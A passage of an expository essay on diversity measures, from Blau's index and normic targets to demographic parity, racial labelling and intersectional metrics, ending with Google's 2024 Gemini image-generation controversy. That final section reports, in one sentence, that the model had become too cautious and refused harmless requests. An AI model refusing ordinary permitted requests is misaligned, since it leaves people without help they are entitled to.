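Fazelpour and De-Arteaga imagine a population of four ethnic groups with shares (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). The first group has long been over-represented in positions of power, while the fourth has historically faced exclusion. The table compares three possible committees, G1, G2 and G3. Its last column uses an illustrative normic target of (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4), which gives the fourth group the share that the first has in the population.

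| Committee | Shares | Blau's index (higher is more diverse) | Distance from population (lower is more diverse) | Share outside dominant group (higher is more diverse) | Distance from normic target (lower is more diverse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| G2 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0 | 0.56 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| G3 | 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 |

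Blau's index gives G2 and G3 the same value because it ignores which group has which share. G2 ranks higher on representative diversity, and G3 ranks higher only on the two normic measures. The normic measures rank G1 and G3 differently because one is the share outside the dominant group, which is highest when that group is absent, while the other uses a target in which that group holds a fifth of the seats.

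In their 2021 preprint, Fazelpour and De-Arteaga write that G3 might count as more diverse than G2 in the representative sense. They probably meant the reverse. G2's share of dominant-group members is 20 percentage points too high and its share of excluded-group members is 20 points too low, while G3 is off by 40 points on each. The next sentence begins "Suppose, however," and introduces the normic argument for G3, which would be an odd contrast if G3 were already the more diverse group.

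The three concepts lead to different targets in the image search for "CEO". Representative diversity would call for 27 women in the first hundred pictures, to match their share of chief executives. Balance between women and men would call for 50, and a normic target could be higher. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga think the right choice depends on what a search engine is for. If it is meant to mirror the world, representative diversity fits best. If gender is irrelevant to the query, balance may be better, just as a dictionary does not define a surgeon as a man. Normic diversity becomes more relevant if search results shape what people believe about who can lead a company.

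People can also combine concepts. When British Columbia set up a bank of human tissue for medical research, organizers recruited members of the public to discuss its ethics. They chose participants roughly in proportion to the census, but included at least two people from First Nations and at least two with genetic or chronic disabilities. Both groups got more than their proportional share because the bank might affect them more than others. Steel and colleagues call this a hybrid of representative and normic diversity.

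Confusing the concepts leads to bad inferences. Aparna Joshi and Hyuntak Roh reviewed workplace studies and found that greater gender diversity was more likely to cause discord in mostly male settings than in balanced ones. They concluded that the harm is weaker where a group is already balanced. But Steel and colleagues point out that the mostly male groups were also dominated by the group with higher status. The discord could therefore be due to the imbalance or to men's higher status, so the studies do not show what would happen if a few men joined a mostly female team.

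### Where the two fairness criteria fit

Demographic parity requires a selected set to have the same group proportions as its pool, so it can measure representative diversity once someone has justified the pool as the reference population. Suppose the population in the example is a pool of applicants, a tenth of whom get a place. The groups' selection rates would then be 15, 10, 10 and 0 percent for G2, and 0, 10, 10 and 30 percent for G3. The largest gap between two rates is 15 percentage points for G2 and 30 for G3, so G2 is also closer to parity by this measure. The ratio in the four-fifths rule, which is the lowest rate divided by the highest, does not distinguish the two committees, because each leaves out one group entirely and the ratio is therefore zero for both.

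Equalized odds fits none of the three concepts. In the training program example, the lottery and the rule that took qualified people first selected the same number from each group, but only the lottery satisfied equalized odds. The two sets would score the same on any measure based on a set's make-up, with or without a reference population or a dominant group. A partial exception is a program that selects only qualified people. Equalized odds then makes the set match the qualified applicants, but so would demographic parity applied to those applicants alone.

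Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) still group the two criteria together in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, listing equal error rates alongside demographic parity as ways of treating diversity as balanced outcomes across groups.

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga note that demographic parity serves as a measure of both representative diversity and disparate impact. The two uses may call for different reference populations, such as the general public for diversity and the applicants for disparate impact. Even when the reference population is the same, they support different conclusions. A mismatch between the groups' shares of the selected set and their shares of the population is enough to show that the set is less representative, but whether anyone suffered discrimination depends on how the selection worked.

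A fair lottery can produce a very uneven set. If it draws ten people from a large pool with equal numbers of men and women, there is about an 11 percent chance that eight or more will be of the same gender. That set would be unrepresentative and fail the four-fifths rule, even though nobody had discriminated. Conversely, a firm can discriminate against women and still choose interviewees who match its applicant pool. If its female applicants are better qualified on average, it could hold them to a higher standard and still select both genders at the same rate.

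### How different the categories are

The measures described so far treat all categories as equally far apart. Steel and colleagues observe that one might judge a group of Christians and Jews less diverse than a group of Christians and Sikhs, because Judaism is closer to Christianity than Sikhism is. Several other measures take such similarities into account.

Weitzman (1992), in *On Diversity*, built the diversity of a set from the distances between its members. In the simplest version, one adds the members one at a time, and each new member *x* contributes its distance to the nearest member already in the set *S*:

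*v*(*S* ∪ {*x*}) − *v*(*S*) = min *d*(*x*, *y*), over all *y* in *S*

Suppose a whale and a rhinoceros are 1 unit apart and a shark is 3 units from each. The second and third animals together add 4 units in any order. In a committee with a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing member, however, the order can matter. If neighbors are 1 unit apart and the extremes are 2 apart, the second and third members add 1 + 1 = 2 units when the order runs from left to right, but 2 + 1 = 3 when the centrist comes last. The formula gives the same total in every order only if the two largest distances among any three members are equal, as they are in an evolutionary tree. Weitzman also proposed a more general formula, but Nehring and Puppe object in *Diversity* that it allows an item to add more to a larger set than to a smaller one.

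Nehring and Puppe prefer to count features. Each relevant feature gets a weight, and the diversity of a set is the total weight of all features that at least one member has. Suppose the whale, the rhinoceros and the shark each have features with a total weight of 6, and the only shared feature is "mammal", with a weight of 2. The whale and the shark together have a diversity of 12, and the whale and the rhinoceros 10, because "mammal" counts once. If "ocean-living" were also counted, and had more weight than "mammal", the whale would have more in common with the shark than with the rhinoceros. The choice of features and weights therefore affects the result as much as the formula does.

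For large collections of pictures or texts, researchers can use the Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng proposed in *The Vendi Score* (2022). One starts with a table of the similarity between every pair of the *n* items, from 0 for completely unlike to 1 for identical, and divides it by *n*. The eigenvalues λᵢ of this table, which are numbers that summarize its structure, add up to 1. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

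*VS* = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The Vendi Score ranges from 1, when all items are identical, to *n*, the number of items, when no two have anything in common. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) describes it as an effective number of unique items. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds a family of scores that differ in how much they emphasize common or rare kinds of item.

The Vendi score measures balanced diversity if members of the same ethnic group count as identical and members of different groups as completely unlike. It is then 4 for G1 and 2.59 for both G2 and G3. But if the dominant group and the second group have a similarity of 0.5, G2's score falls to 2.37 because it contains both groups, while G3's stays at 2.59. G3 then scores higher than G2 for a reason unrelated to power. If the excluded group resembled the second group instead, G3 would score lower than G2.

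The person using the score chooses how to measure similarity. If they compare colors and shapes, pictures of white men in many different settings would get a high score. The score then measures heterogeneity in Mitchell's sense, and a more elaborate formula does not make it a measure of social diversity.

Harrison and Klein (2007), in *What's the Difference?*, divide diversity within a group into separation, variety and disparity. They illustrate each with a research team of eight people. In the separation team, half the members revere a research method and half disparage it. In the variety team, each member has a different professional background. The disparity team has one eminent professor and seven novices. Variety is the same idea as balanced diversity. Separation is greatest when a group is polarized, and disparity is greatest when one person has nearly all the status or pay.

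One kind of diversity can increase while another decreases. Suppose a team of ten people rates a policy from 1 to 5. If two people choose each rating, Blau's index is 0.8 and the standard deviation, a common measure of spread, is 1.41. If five choose 1 and five choose 5, Blau's index falls to 0.5 and the standard deviation rises to 2. The polarized team has more separation but less balance. Few people who call for more diversity want polarized teams or unequal pay, so they need to specify which kind they mean.

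Steel and colleagues are not persuaded that variety, separation and disparity are separate concepts. Harrison and Klein reserve variety for categories, and separation and disparity for quantities, but income can be either, depending on whether a researcher records it as a bracket or an amount. Steel and colleagues would rather treat similarity as an optional addition to any of their own three concepts.

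### Objections to normic diversity

Normic diversity requires someone to name a dominant group or set a target, and critics can ask who has the right to do so. One reply is that balance and representativeness also involve value judgments. Balance depends on how the categories are drawn. If one religion on a list of three is split in two, its members' share of a balanced set rises from a third to half. Representativeness depends on the choice of reference population. Steel and colleagues think that distinguishing the concepts makes such choices explicit.

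This reply shows that other concepts of diversity also need a judgment, but the one normic diversity needs is particularly contentious. People can look up a group's share of the population in a census, while claims about which groups dominate involve disputed history. Stinson and Vlaad (2024), in *A feeling for the algorithm*, argue that the usual notions of diversity in AI are too weak, but that advocates often defend stronger ones on normative grounds unconnected to what decision-makers in the field value. The organizers in British Columbia had an easier case to make because they tied their exceptions to the topic of the discussion and asked for only two people from each group.

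It is also unclear how long a normic target should apply. The norm varies with the setting. Steel and colleagues cite a review of nursing students abroad in which British students would count as diverse in Sweden and Swedish students in Britain. In principle the norm can also change over time, because a group that has lost its dominance is no longer the norm, but the formulas include no test for when dominance has ended. If diversity is measured as the share of people outside the dominant group, it is highest when nobody from that group is left. A target at least provides a stopping point, but an institution would still have to decide when to review it and what evidence would lead it to drop or change it.

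Some critics may also doubt that normic diversity is a kind of diversity. A committee drawn entirely from the excluded group would score a perfect 1 on the share outside the dominant group, even though all its members belong to the same category. Under this concept, even one person can count as "diverse". Steel and colleagues point out that people do use the word this way, and they found research papers about "diverse students" and "diverse scientists". But common usage does not show that the idea is coherent, and one could describe the same goal as including people whom others have shut out.

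A better defense comes from ecology, where some conservation biologists value a site for having species that are rare in the surrounding region, even if the site itself has little variety. Similarly, a committee drawn from one excluded group can make decision-makers more varied overall if most other committees consist of the dominant group. This defense no longer applies once the other committees have changed, because this one then stops adding variety. It also does not cover every case, since a group can be the norm because of its status rather than its numbers.

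The philosopher Sandra Harding gives a different reason for preferring the normic concept. She contrasts it with "mere diversity", which would require including a wide range of political views, even white supremacist ones. A supporter of balance could answer that the context determines which categories count, so nobody has to balance every attribute. But deciding to leave out oppressive views requires a judgment about power, and normic diversity makes that kind of judgment explicit.

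### Balanced by group and narrow in content

When applied to gender or ethnicity, all three concepts describe who is in a set, not how varied its content is. Researchers who study language models often focus on who is represented. For example, *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, the 2026 paper on the diversity of model outputs, treats fair representation as the goal in social settings, where models fail when they fall back on dominant demographic, cultural or ideological defaults. Kirsten and colleagues argue that one should also ask what knowledge a model makes available. They define epistemic diversity as the range of valid answers, explanations and ways of reasoning that a model offers in response to a question.

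They illustrate the difference with three groups that each hold several pieces of knowledge. A system that presents one piece from each group represents the groups equally but omits most of what they know. Similarly, suppose a model writes a hundred short biographies of physicists, fifty about Albert Einstein and fifty about Marie Curie. The genders are equally represented, so Blau's index for two genders is at its maximum of 0.5, but a reader learns about only two physicists. If the model instead described a hundred different male physicists, the reader would learn about many more people, but none of them would be women.

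Kirsten and colleagues asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and some small open models, for texts about a well-known member of one of six professions, and compared the names with Wikipedia's lists. Together, the models named between 2 and 24 percent of the people on each list. When asked about a famous physicist, the models mostly chose Einstein. The percentages partly reflect the length of the lists, since a hundred answers about one person each can cover at most a hundred people. A smaller test avoids this problem by counting the different valid names in ten ordinary answers to the same prompt. The models produced between 1.9 and 4 on average. In ten attempts to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, the models gave only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians have published at least 200 proofs.

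The models often produced more names when asked for ten answers at once or repeatedly asked for a different person, though some also began to give made-up or incorrect names. How narrow a model's answers are therefore depends partly on how people use it. Narrow answers are not always a fault, because someone who wants one reliable proof does not need 200.

These experiments did not test whether the answers were balanced by group. The claim that a balanced set can be narrow therefore rests on examples like the one about Einstein and Curie, which are enough to show that this is possible. Measuring epistemic diversity requires a list of valid answers, much as measuring representative diversity requires a reference population. Kirsten and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia's lists are incomplete and may reflect existing biases. If a list of physicists consisted mostly of men, a model could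 name everyone on it and still mention few women.

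## Whether a measure may treat all group labels alike

Like Blau's index, demographic parity and equalized odds make no distinction between one group and another. Denton and colleagues used the phrase "arbitrary heterogeneity" for engineering work on search results, but one can turn the complaint into an argument against the two fairness criteria:

1. People value diversity because some differences, such as race and gender, govern access to power.
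2. Demographic parity and equalized odds give the same result whatever the group labels stand for.
3. The two criteria therefore cannot track what people value about diversity.

The first premise leaves aside the epistemic reasons for wanting diversity. For those who value diversity as a matter of social justice, the argument depends on what "the same result" means and whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

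### Swapping the labels

Suppose the training program selects 25 percent of white applicants and 10 percent of Black applicants, a gap of 15 percentage points. If someone swaps the labels "white" and "Black" throughout the records, the program now favors Black applicants, but the gap is still 15 points because the swap only exchanges the two sides of the equation for demographic parity. The same is true of equalized odds, as long as the labels are also swapped in the counts of qualified and unqualified people.

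If we replace race with eye color, so that *a* stands for brown eyes and *b* for blue eyes, and keep all the counts the same, both criteria also give the same results as before.

The name-swapping test separates the fairness criteria from normic measures, which name a dominant group. A normic measure such as the share of people outside that group changes if the groups trade places, unless someone also changes which one counts as dominant. But every formula passes the eye-color test, including normic ones, because someone could apply the same formula with brown-eyed people as the dominant group. The second premise is therefore true, but the part about eye color isn't a weakness specific to parity or equalized odds.

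Mitchell and colleagues proposed metrics to separate socially significant diversity from mere heterogeneity, but even their diversity score treats all attributes alike. It takes a list of attributes, each with a lower and an upper bound on its share of the set, and checks how well the set fits the bounds. The calculation would work the same way for shoe colors as for gender or race. The score measures diversity in their sense only because their written definition tells users to choose attributes such as gender or race. It does have one advantage over parity in the name-swapping test. Swapping the names of two groups can change the score, because a user can set different bounds for each group.

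### What the user supplies

A defender of the criteria can accept both premises but deny that the conclusion follows. Addition works the same way for any quantity, but a shopkeeper can use it to track income because the shopkeeper knows which numbers are dollars. Likewise, a firm that compares interview rates by gender has usually chosen gender because of how employers have treated women. The formula, the attribute and the reference population can together track something that the formula alone cannot. Mitchell and colleagues treat the attributes and bounds as design choices that subject experts and a broad range of users should consider carefully.

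*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) gives an example much like the one about eye color. An admissions officer who rejects applicants with attached earlobes, perhaps because a childhood bully had them, is irrational and unkind. But attached earlobes have no social meaning, so the rejection lacks what makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong. If teachers and parents across society steered children with attached earlobes away from mathematics, the same rejection would become a form of discrimination. The example supports the defender's reply, because the difference between earlobes and sex lies in social facts that a user can know before calculating anything.

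Hu and Kohler-Hausmann draw the more demanding conclusion that nobody can debate what is fair to a group without first saying what makes it a group. They argue that sex is a social status made up of practices, expectations and beliefs. They discuss graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university accepted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female ones. The gap vanished when researchers compared men and women within each department, because women had applied more often to the departments that were hardest to get into. Parity therefore fails for the university as a whole but roughly holds within departments. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject the argument that only the comparison within departments is relevant because applicants chose where to apply. They say the association between men and mathematics is part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman, so holding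 the department constant removes part of what one wanted to examine. They conclude that choosing the comparison already requires a view of what sex is, but not that Berkeley discriminated.

They mainly object to causal models that estimate what would happen if someone's sex changed and everything else about them stayed the same. Their argument is therefore a greater problem for counterfactual fairness than for demographic parity, which only compares rates. An employer can record applicants' sex and compare interview rates, and still agree that social practices explain why the comparison matters.

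Choosing an attribute for the formula does not specify which group is worse off. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, object that group fairness criteria treat racial groups as mathematically comparable and so deny the hierarchy between them. Someone who reads the training program's results can correct for this by checking which group is 15 points behind, but software that enforces parity automatically cannot. It would treat a college's deliberately higher admission rate for an excluded group as an error to remove.

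Critics of normic diversity may consider this symmetry a virtue, since nobody has to name a dominant group.

### Harms that differ from group to group

Even a well-chosen attribute may need its own measure. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, argues that researchers too often develop a method for one kind of discrimination and apply it unchanged to others. One widely used test of language models takes 16 stereotypes from the research literature and applies each to every group on a list. "Women should not be in the STEM fields" becomes "Asians should not be in the STEM fields", which is not a stereotype and may be the opposite of one. Calling someone "articulate" can subtly insult a Black person, but members of other marginalized groups are unlikely to take it as an insult.

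Other instruments have the same problem. The Bogardus social distance scale, from the 1920s, measures prejudice partly by asking whether people would marry a member of another group. Refusing to marry someone of another race may be a sign of racial prejudice, but a heterosexual man's refusal to marry a man is little evidence of what he thinks of men. Wang also describes a test that has language models make decisions about people of various ages, then compares the decisions for people over 60 with those for everyone younger. The main American law against age discrimination in employment protects workers from about age 40. Because the test puts 50-year-olds in the comparison group, it could understate age discrimination if a model treated them badly.

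Wang's case study is a chatbot that teaches algebra. A developer might require it to treat boys and girls identically. For race, identical treatment may be the wrong goal, because earlier research found that word problems suited to students' culture and language can improve their learning. For age, the chatbot should suit teenagers without talking down to adults. Passing one test of equal treatment for gender, race and age would not make it a good tutor for everyone.

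Two lines of experimental work support the argument. Hate speech detectors built for a particular group or type of hatred performed better than generic ones. One study found that the kind of hatred, such as racism or sexism, affected the wording more than whether the target belonged to a dominant or a marginalized group. Researchers also compared 19 methods for keeping a model accurate when its data change, for example when some groups become more common. None did consistently well across datasets and attributes.

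This evidence mostly concerns the content of language and the training of models. It does not show that a selection rate works for gender but fails for race. Wang accepts that the same measure often works well for different groups, gives wage gaps as an example, and asks only that researchers justify applying a measure from one group to another. Selection rates are similar to wage gaps, since a person turned down for an interview loses the same opportunity whether the reason was race or gender.

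Wang's examples do affect what goes into the formula. Sorting Americans into Black and white leaves out about 11 percent of the population, while sorting them into men and women leaves out 1 or 2 percent. A researcher might reasonably count a multiracial person in two racial groups, but counting a non-binary person as both a man and a woman could be harmful. Reference populations differ too, since researchers commonly assume half women and half men almost anywhere, but American Indians and Alaska Natives make up about 3 percent of the population in the United States and 22 percent in Alaska. Two audits could therefore use the same parity equation and still need quite different preparation.

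### How people get their labels

Hanna and colleagues argue that giving each person one label from a short list misrepresents race, which social scientists regard as a product of history and institutions. In the late nineteenth century, the US census classified some people as "quadroon" or "octoroon" by their supposed fraction of Black ancestry. Interviewers decided which race to record until 1960, when the census began asking people to identify themselves. A 1977 government directive set out five standard groups for federal agencies, and companies and schools adopted them too. A revision in 1997 separated Pacific Islanders from Asians, made Hispanic an ethnicity instead of a race, and let people choose more than one race. A person's label could therefore change between censuses even if nothing about the person had changed.

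Hanna and colleagues draw on work by the sociologist Wendy Roth to distinguish several things that researchers may be measuring when they record race, each suited to different research questions.

| What is recorded | How researchers obtain it | What it can help to study |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | An open question about how people see themselves | Voting, social networks, attitudes |
| Self-classification | A form with fixed options | Population change, rates of illness |
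| Observed race | An interviewer's or annotator's judgment | Discrimination, segregation, criminal justice |
| Reflected race | A question about how others see the person | Perceived discrimination |
| Phenotype | Skin color, hair texture and other features | Discrimination, social and economic gaps |

The table gives reason to qualify the objection to ascribed labels, which are labels assigned by someone else. A landlord who discriminates acts on what the landlord sees, so an observer's label may be better than the tenant's own for detecting discrimination. But an observer's label is a poor substitute for people's own labels when measuring whether they feel represented by a set of pictures. An institution that uses demographic parity both to detect discrimination and to measure diversity may therefore need two sets of labels.

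Researchers often do not know which kind of label they have. The best-known dispute about algorithmic fairness concerns the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. The news organization ProPublica compared error rates for Black and white defendants, and many researchers have since reused its data. When Hanna and colleagues asked one of the journalists how the county had assigned the race labels, he did not know. Police records may rely on what people say about themselves, on other state records or on an officer's impression, and different files can list the same person under different races.

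Labels can also depend on the outcomes that researchers want to compare. Hanna and colleagues cite studies in which people who had become unemployed or gone to prison were more likely to report a darker racial identity afterward. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 white people and 100 of 1,000 Black people go to prison, and that 10 of the white prisoners later identify as Black. Under the later labels, the imprisonment rate is 9.1 percent for white people (90 of 990) and 10.9 percent for Black people (110 of 1,010), although both rates were 10 percent under the original labels.

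Software that assigns labels introduces further errors. In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) evaluated commercial services that infer gender from photographs and found them unable to classify people with non-binary genders. Two services gave different genders for Scheuerman, who is a man, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019). The researchers want companies to replace gender classification with descriptions such as "long hair" or "make-up". Such descriptions would avoid labelling a man as a woman, but they could not be used to calculate the share of women in a set.

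The errors also vary between groups. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong in up to 34.7 percent of cases, compared with 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. These figures are old, but such errors can distort a diversity measure. Suppose a set contains 50 pictures of darker-skinned women and 50 of lighter-skinned men. A program with those error rates would report about 33 women and 67 men. A search engine that used the program's labels to balance the set would add women even though the set was already balanced.

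### The Supreme Court on racial categories

The U.S. Supreme Court made a similar complaint on legal grounds in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), when it ruled against the race-conscious admissions programs of Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Under American law, the government may classify people by race only if doing so is necessary to achieve a compelling interest. The universities said they wanted a diverse student body, but the Court doubted that their racial categories served this aim. It considered some too broad, since "Asian" combines people from South and East Asia, and others undefined or incomplete. The University of North Carolina's lawyer could not say how the university classified applicants from the Middle East.

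In an example that resembles the arguments about diversity measures, the Court also said that the universities' approach would favor a class with 15 percent of students from Mexico over one with 10 percent from several Latin American countries, because the first had more Hispanic students. Someone interested in variety of background might well prefer the second.

Bernstein (2023) notes in *Students for Fair Admissions and the End of Racial Classification* that the racial categories came from a federal classification from the 1970s. He reads the decision as finding them so arbitrary that using them was unconstitutional, which would expose many other race-based policies to challenge. This is an advocate's reading, and the decision also had other grounds. The casebook *American Constitutionalism* lists three: the benefits of diversity were too vague, racial categories were not necessary to achieve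 those benefits, and the programs had no end date. The Court also held that universities may never use race as a stereotype or count it against an applicant.

Hanna and colleagues agree with the Court that the categories are crude but disagree about the remedy. Hanna's group wants researchers to record race more carefully and pay more attention to hierarchy. The Court wanted universities to stop deciding on the basis of race. It repeated Justice Lewis Powell's view from 1978 that equal protection cannot mean one thing for one person and something else for a person of another color. Powell's principle resembles the name-swapping test, except that the Court requires symmetry between racial groups rather than treating it as a defect. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that American society has never been colorblind and that the Constitution allows race-conscious means of enforcing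 equality.

American law applies different rules to different attributes, much as Wang recommends for measures of discrimination. Wang points out that courts examine government classifications by gender less strictly than those by race. Employment law on age even treats age groups differently, protecting older workers but not younger ones.

### Combinations of attributes

A measure can also miss people who belong to two groups at once. Suppose a company has 1,000 applicants and selects 200 of them:

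| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Black men | 100 | 35 | 35% |
| White women | 400 | 95 | 23.75% |
| White men | 400 | 65 | 16.25% |
| All women | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| All men | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| All Black applicants | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| All white applicants | 800 | 160 | 20% |

The company satisfies demographic parity by gender and by race, but it selects only one in twenty Black women. It could reject every Black woman and still satisfy parity by both gender and race, by selecting 40 Black men, 100 white women and 60 white men. Even when the total numbers of women, men, Black applicants and white applicants selected are fixed, the number of Black women selected can vary.

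Mitchell and colleagues give an example from film recommendations. A Black woman asks for suggestions, and half the films she gets star Black men and half star white women. The list is balanced by race and gender, but she may still feel excluded.

One remedy is to require parity for every combination of attributes, but a small set cannot include them all. Oesterling, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval*, therefore proposed a single number for the worst mismatch. The user chooses a reference population and a collection *C* of functions. In the simplest case, each function *c* equals 1 for members of some group and 0 for everyone else. The metric is the largest difference between a function's average in the set and its average in the population:

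MPR = max | average of *c* in the set − average of *c* in the population |, over all *c* in *C*

With the applicants as the reference population, the metric is 0 (a perfect match) if *C* contains only "woman" and "Black". If *C* also contains "Black woman", the metric is 0.075, because Black women make up 10 percent of the applicants and 2.5 percent of those selected.

For larger problems, *C* can contain all groups defined by a few yes-or-no questions about race, gender and age, or functions of the numbers that a computer uses to represent each picture. The researchers' search algorithm repeatedly looks for the function with the worst mismatch and adjusts the results. In experiments with four image collections, it balanced this metric against the relevance of the pictures better than competing methods did.

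The metric solves the problem in the table, but only for groups that *C* can express. It also compares shares rather than selection rates, so small groups have little effect on the result. If a group makes up 1 percent of the population and the set leaves it out, the mismatch is only 0.01, which is within the limit for a user who allows mismatches of up to 0.05. Like parity, the metric gives the same result if someone swaps the groups' names throughout the data. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that a biased reference population leads to biased results and that the metric may not match people's sense of being represented.

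Wang is less worried about the number of combinations because nobody needs to examine all of them. When the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced intersectionality in 1989, she made her point by comparing only Black and white women and men. On this view, Black women can face harms that neither Black men nor white women face, so one needs to know something about those harms before choosing what to compare. Searching for the largest mismatch in head counts can show that Black women are missing from a set, but it cannot detect a stereotype that applies only to them.

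### Doing without categories

Despite these objections, labels are necessary for calculating any group's selection rate. Without them, the company in the table could reject every Black woman without leaving statistical evidence. Buolamwini and Gebru needed labels for skin type and gender to discover that the programs worked worst for darker-skinned women. Wang observes that disabled and transgender people have often gone unexamined, and that adding a label to an existing test can make some harms to them measurable. If the US government ends its yearly collection of data on employees' race and sex, as the Trump administration has proposed, large disparities will be harder to find, whether or not the categories were accurate.

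Hanna and colleagues share this concern. Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes proposed replacing race with categories that a computer derives from patterns of segregation. Hanna and colleagues object that people would still read the new categories as race, and that categories based on where people live may not suit a study of courts or employment. Race affects how people treat each other even if it is a social construction, so they want researchers to keep measuring it and to explain how.

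An audit's need for labels does not justify every use of them. An auditor can ask a sample of people to describe themselves and publish only totals, while a search engine that guesses the gender of everyone in its pictures affects far more people and makes mistakes they cannot correct. For cases like the search engine, Denton and colleagues suggest methods that learn from people's own judgments of what represents them.

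Even a careful audit can leave people out. New York City requires companies to check automated hiring tools for bias but lets them exclude any category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, so a tool could reject everyone in such a category and still pass. Many fairness researchers also start from American categories. Wang cites a review of papers from a leading conference, which found that 84 percent of the papers it examined used participants from Western countries. Wang notes that this focus can lead researchers to neglect divisions such as caste in India.

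Caldera's bachelor's thesis, *Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), makes a more radical objection based on the work of the literary theorist Gayatri Spivak, who used the word "subaltern" for people so far from power that they cannot make themselves heard in discussions that affect them. Caldera argues that demographic parity can hold while such people have no say in which categories exist or what counts as a good outcome. An institution may then point to its balanced numbers, or to a few members of the group who have adapted to its expectations, as proof that it has included everyone.

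One of Caldera's examples is British computer science. In 2022, men outnumbered women by 4.4 to 1 among applicants and 4.3 to 1 among first-year students, which is very close to demographic parity. The example illustrates a weakness of using the applicant pool as the reference population, because the figures don't show why so few women applied. It does not really concern the subaltern, since women who apply to British universities can speak for themselves, and Spivak has warned against using the word for every disadvantaged group.

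The thesis is more persuasive about people who had no part in drawing up the categories. If a form has no suitable option for them, its designers can add one, which lets an auditor count them but does not give them influence over what the institution measures or offers. Caldera proposes avoiding AI wherever a subaltern group exists. That would rule out a great many systems, and it would not by itself give anyone a voice, because human officials also sort people into categories those people did not choose.

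## How counting people misses what an image says about them

A set of images can show one group in a misleading or demeaning way even if everyone in it has the right label and the groups appear in the intended proportions. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a set of pictures for "construction worker". The pictures include several genders and skin colors, so the set is diverse. But only the men look like real people who do the job today. The women and people of other genders appear as historical nostalgia, toys, clip art or passive figures.

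### Two sets with the same counts

Suppose two sets of 20 pictures each contain 10 men and 10 women. In the first, the men are at work on modern building sites, while four of the women are in wartime posters, three are toy figures and three are cartoons. In the second, all 20 people are at work on modern building sites. A measure that depends only on how many people belong to each group gives both sets the same result. Both have a Blau's index of 0.5, the same distance from any reference population and the same share of people outside the dominant group. If both sets came from the same pool, the selection rates that demographic parity compares are also the same. A measure of equalized odds could differ between the sets only if the toys and cartoons had been labelled irrelevant to the search.

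This limitation applies to counts of groups, but an annotator can also record other things, such as whether each person is doing the job. In the first set, 100 percent of the men and 0 percent of the women are doing it, while in the second everyone is. Comparing these rates applies demographic parity to how people appear instead of whether they appear, and it distinguishes the two sets. But somebody has to notice what is wrong with the first set before they know what to record.

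Some stereotypes appear only across a set of images. Mitchell and colleagues imagine a search for "work clothing" that returns men's clothes in many colors but women's clothes only in pink. No single pink jacket is objectionable, and the same women's clothes would suit a search for pink women's workwear. One woman might be happy with the results because she likes pink, while another might find that they reinforce an assumption about women. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a set can raise its diversity score by including a wider range of stereotypes. Their inclusion scores, which rate how well a set represents a particular viewer, can reflect a stereotype of the viewer's own group but not of other groups.

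They also tested whether people distinguish diversity from inclusion. Online raters compared sets of pictures for eight occupations and chose the set that was more diverse or more inclusive by gender or skin tone. In the 491 valid responses, sets designed to be both diverse and inclusive did best on both questions. But raters judged sets designed to be diverse but not inclusive as more inclusive than diverse. Men tended to do this, while women rated those sets about equally on both. Asking people a general question about inclusion may therefore not reveal the problem in the construction-worker set, and the result may depend on who is asked.

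### Google's pictures of popes and soldiers

A system can also add diversity regardless of what a picture is supposed to show. Google added image generation to its chatbot Gemini in early February 2024. Within three weeks, users were complaining about Black founding fathers and a female pope, according to Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024). *Google halts AI tool's ability to produce images of people after backlash* (Thorbecke and Duffy, 2024) describes CNN's tests. When CNN asked for a pope, Gemini produced a man and a woman, neither of them white. For a "white farmer in the South", it produced farmers of various genders and ethnicities. But for an Irish grandmother in a Dublin pub, it showed elderly white women. The technology site The Verge asked for a German soldier of 1943 and received pictures of people of color.

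Google announced on February 22 that it was pausing Gemini's images of people. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning, he wrote, "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and was refusing harmless requests. Google began restoring the feature in August 2024, first for paying users and in English. Google's *New in Gemini* mentions technical improvements, better evaluation sets and more adversarial testing.

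Another Google manager, Jack Krawczyk, said the company designed the feature to "reflect our global user base". This is representative diversity with Google's users as the reference population. Those users are a sensible reference for a picture of someone walking a dog, but not for one of the German army in 1943. Unlike the problem with the construction workers, counting can detect this error if it uses the right reference population.

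### The factuality tax

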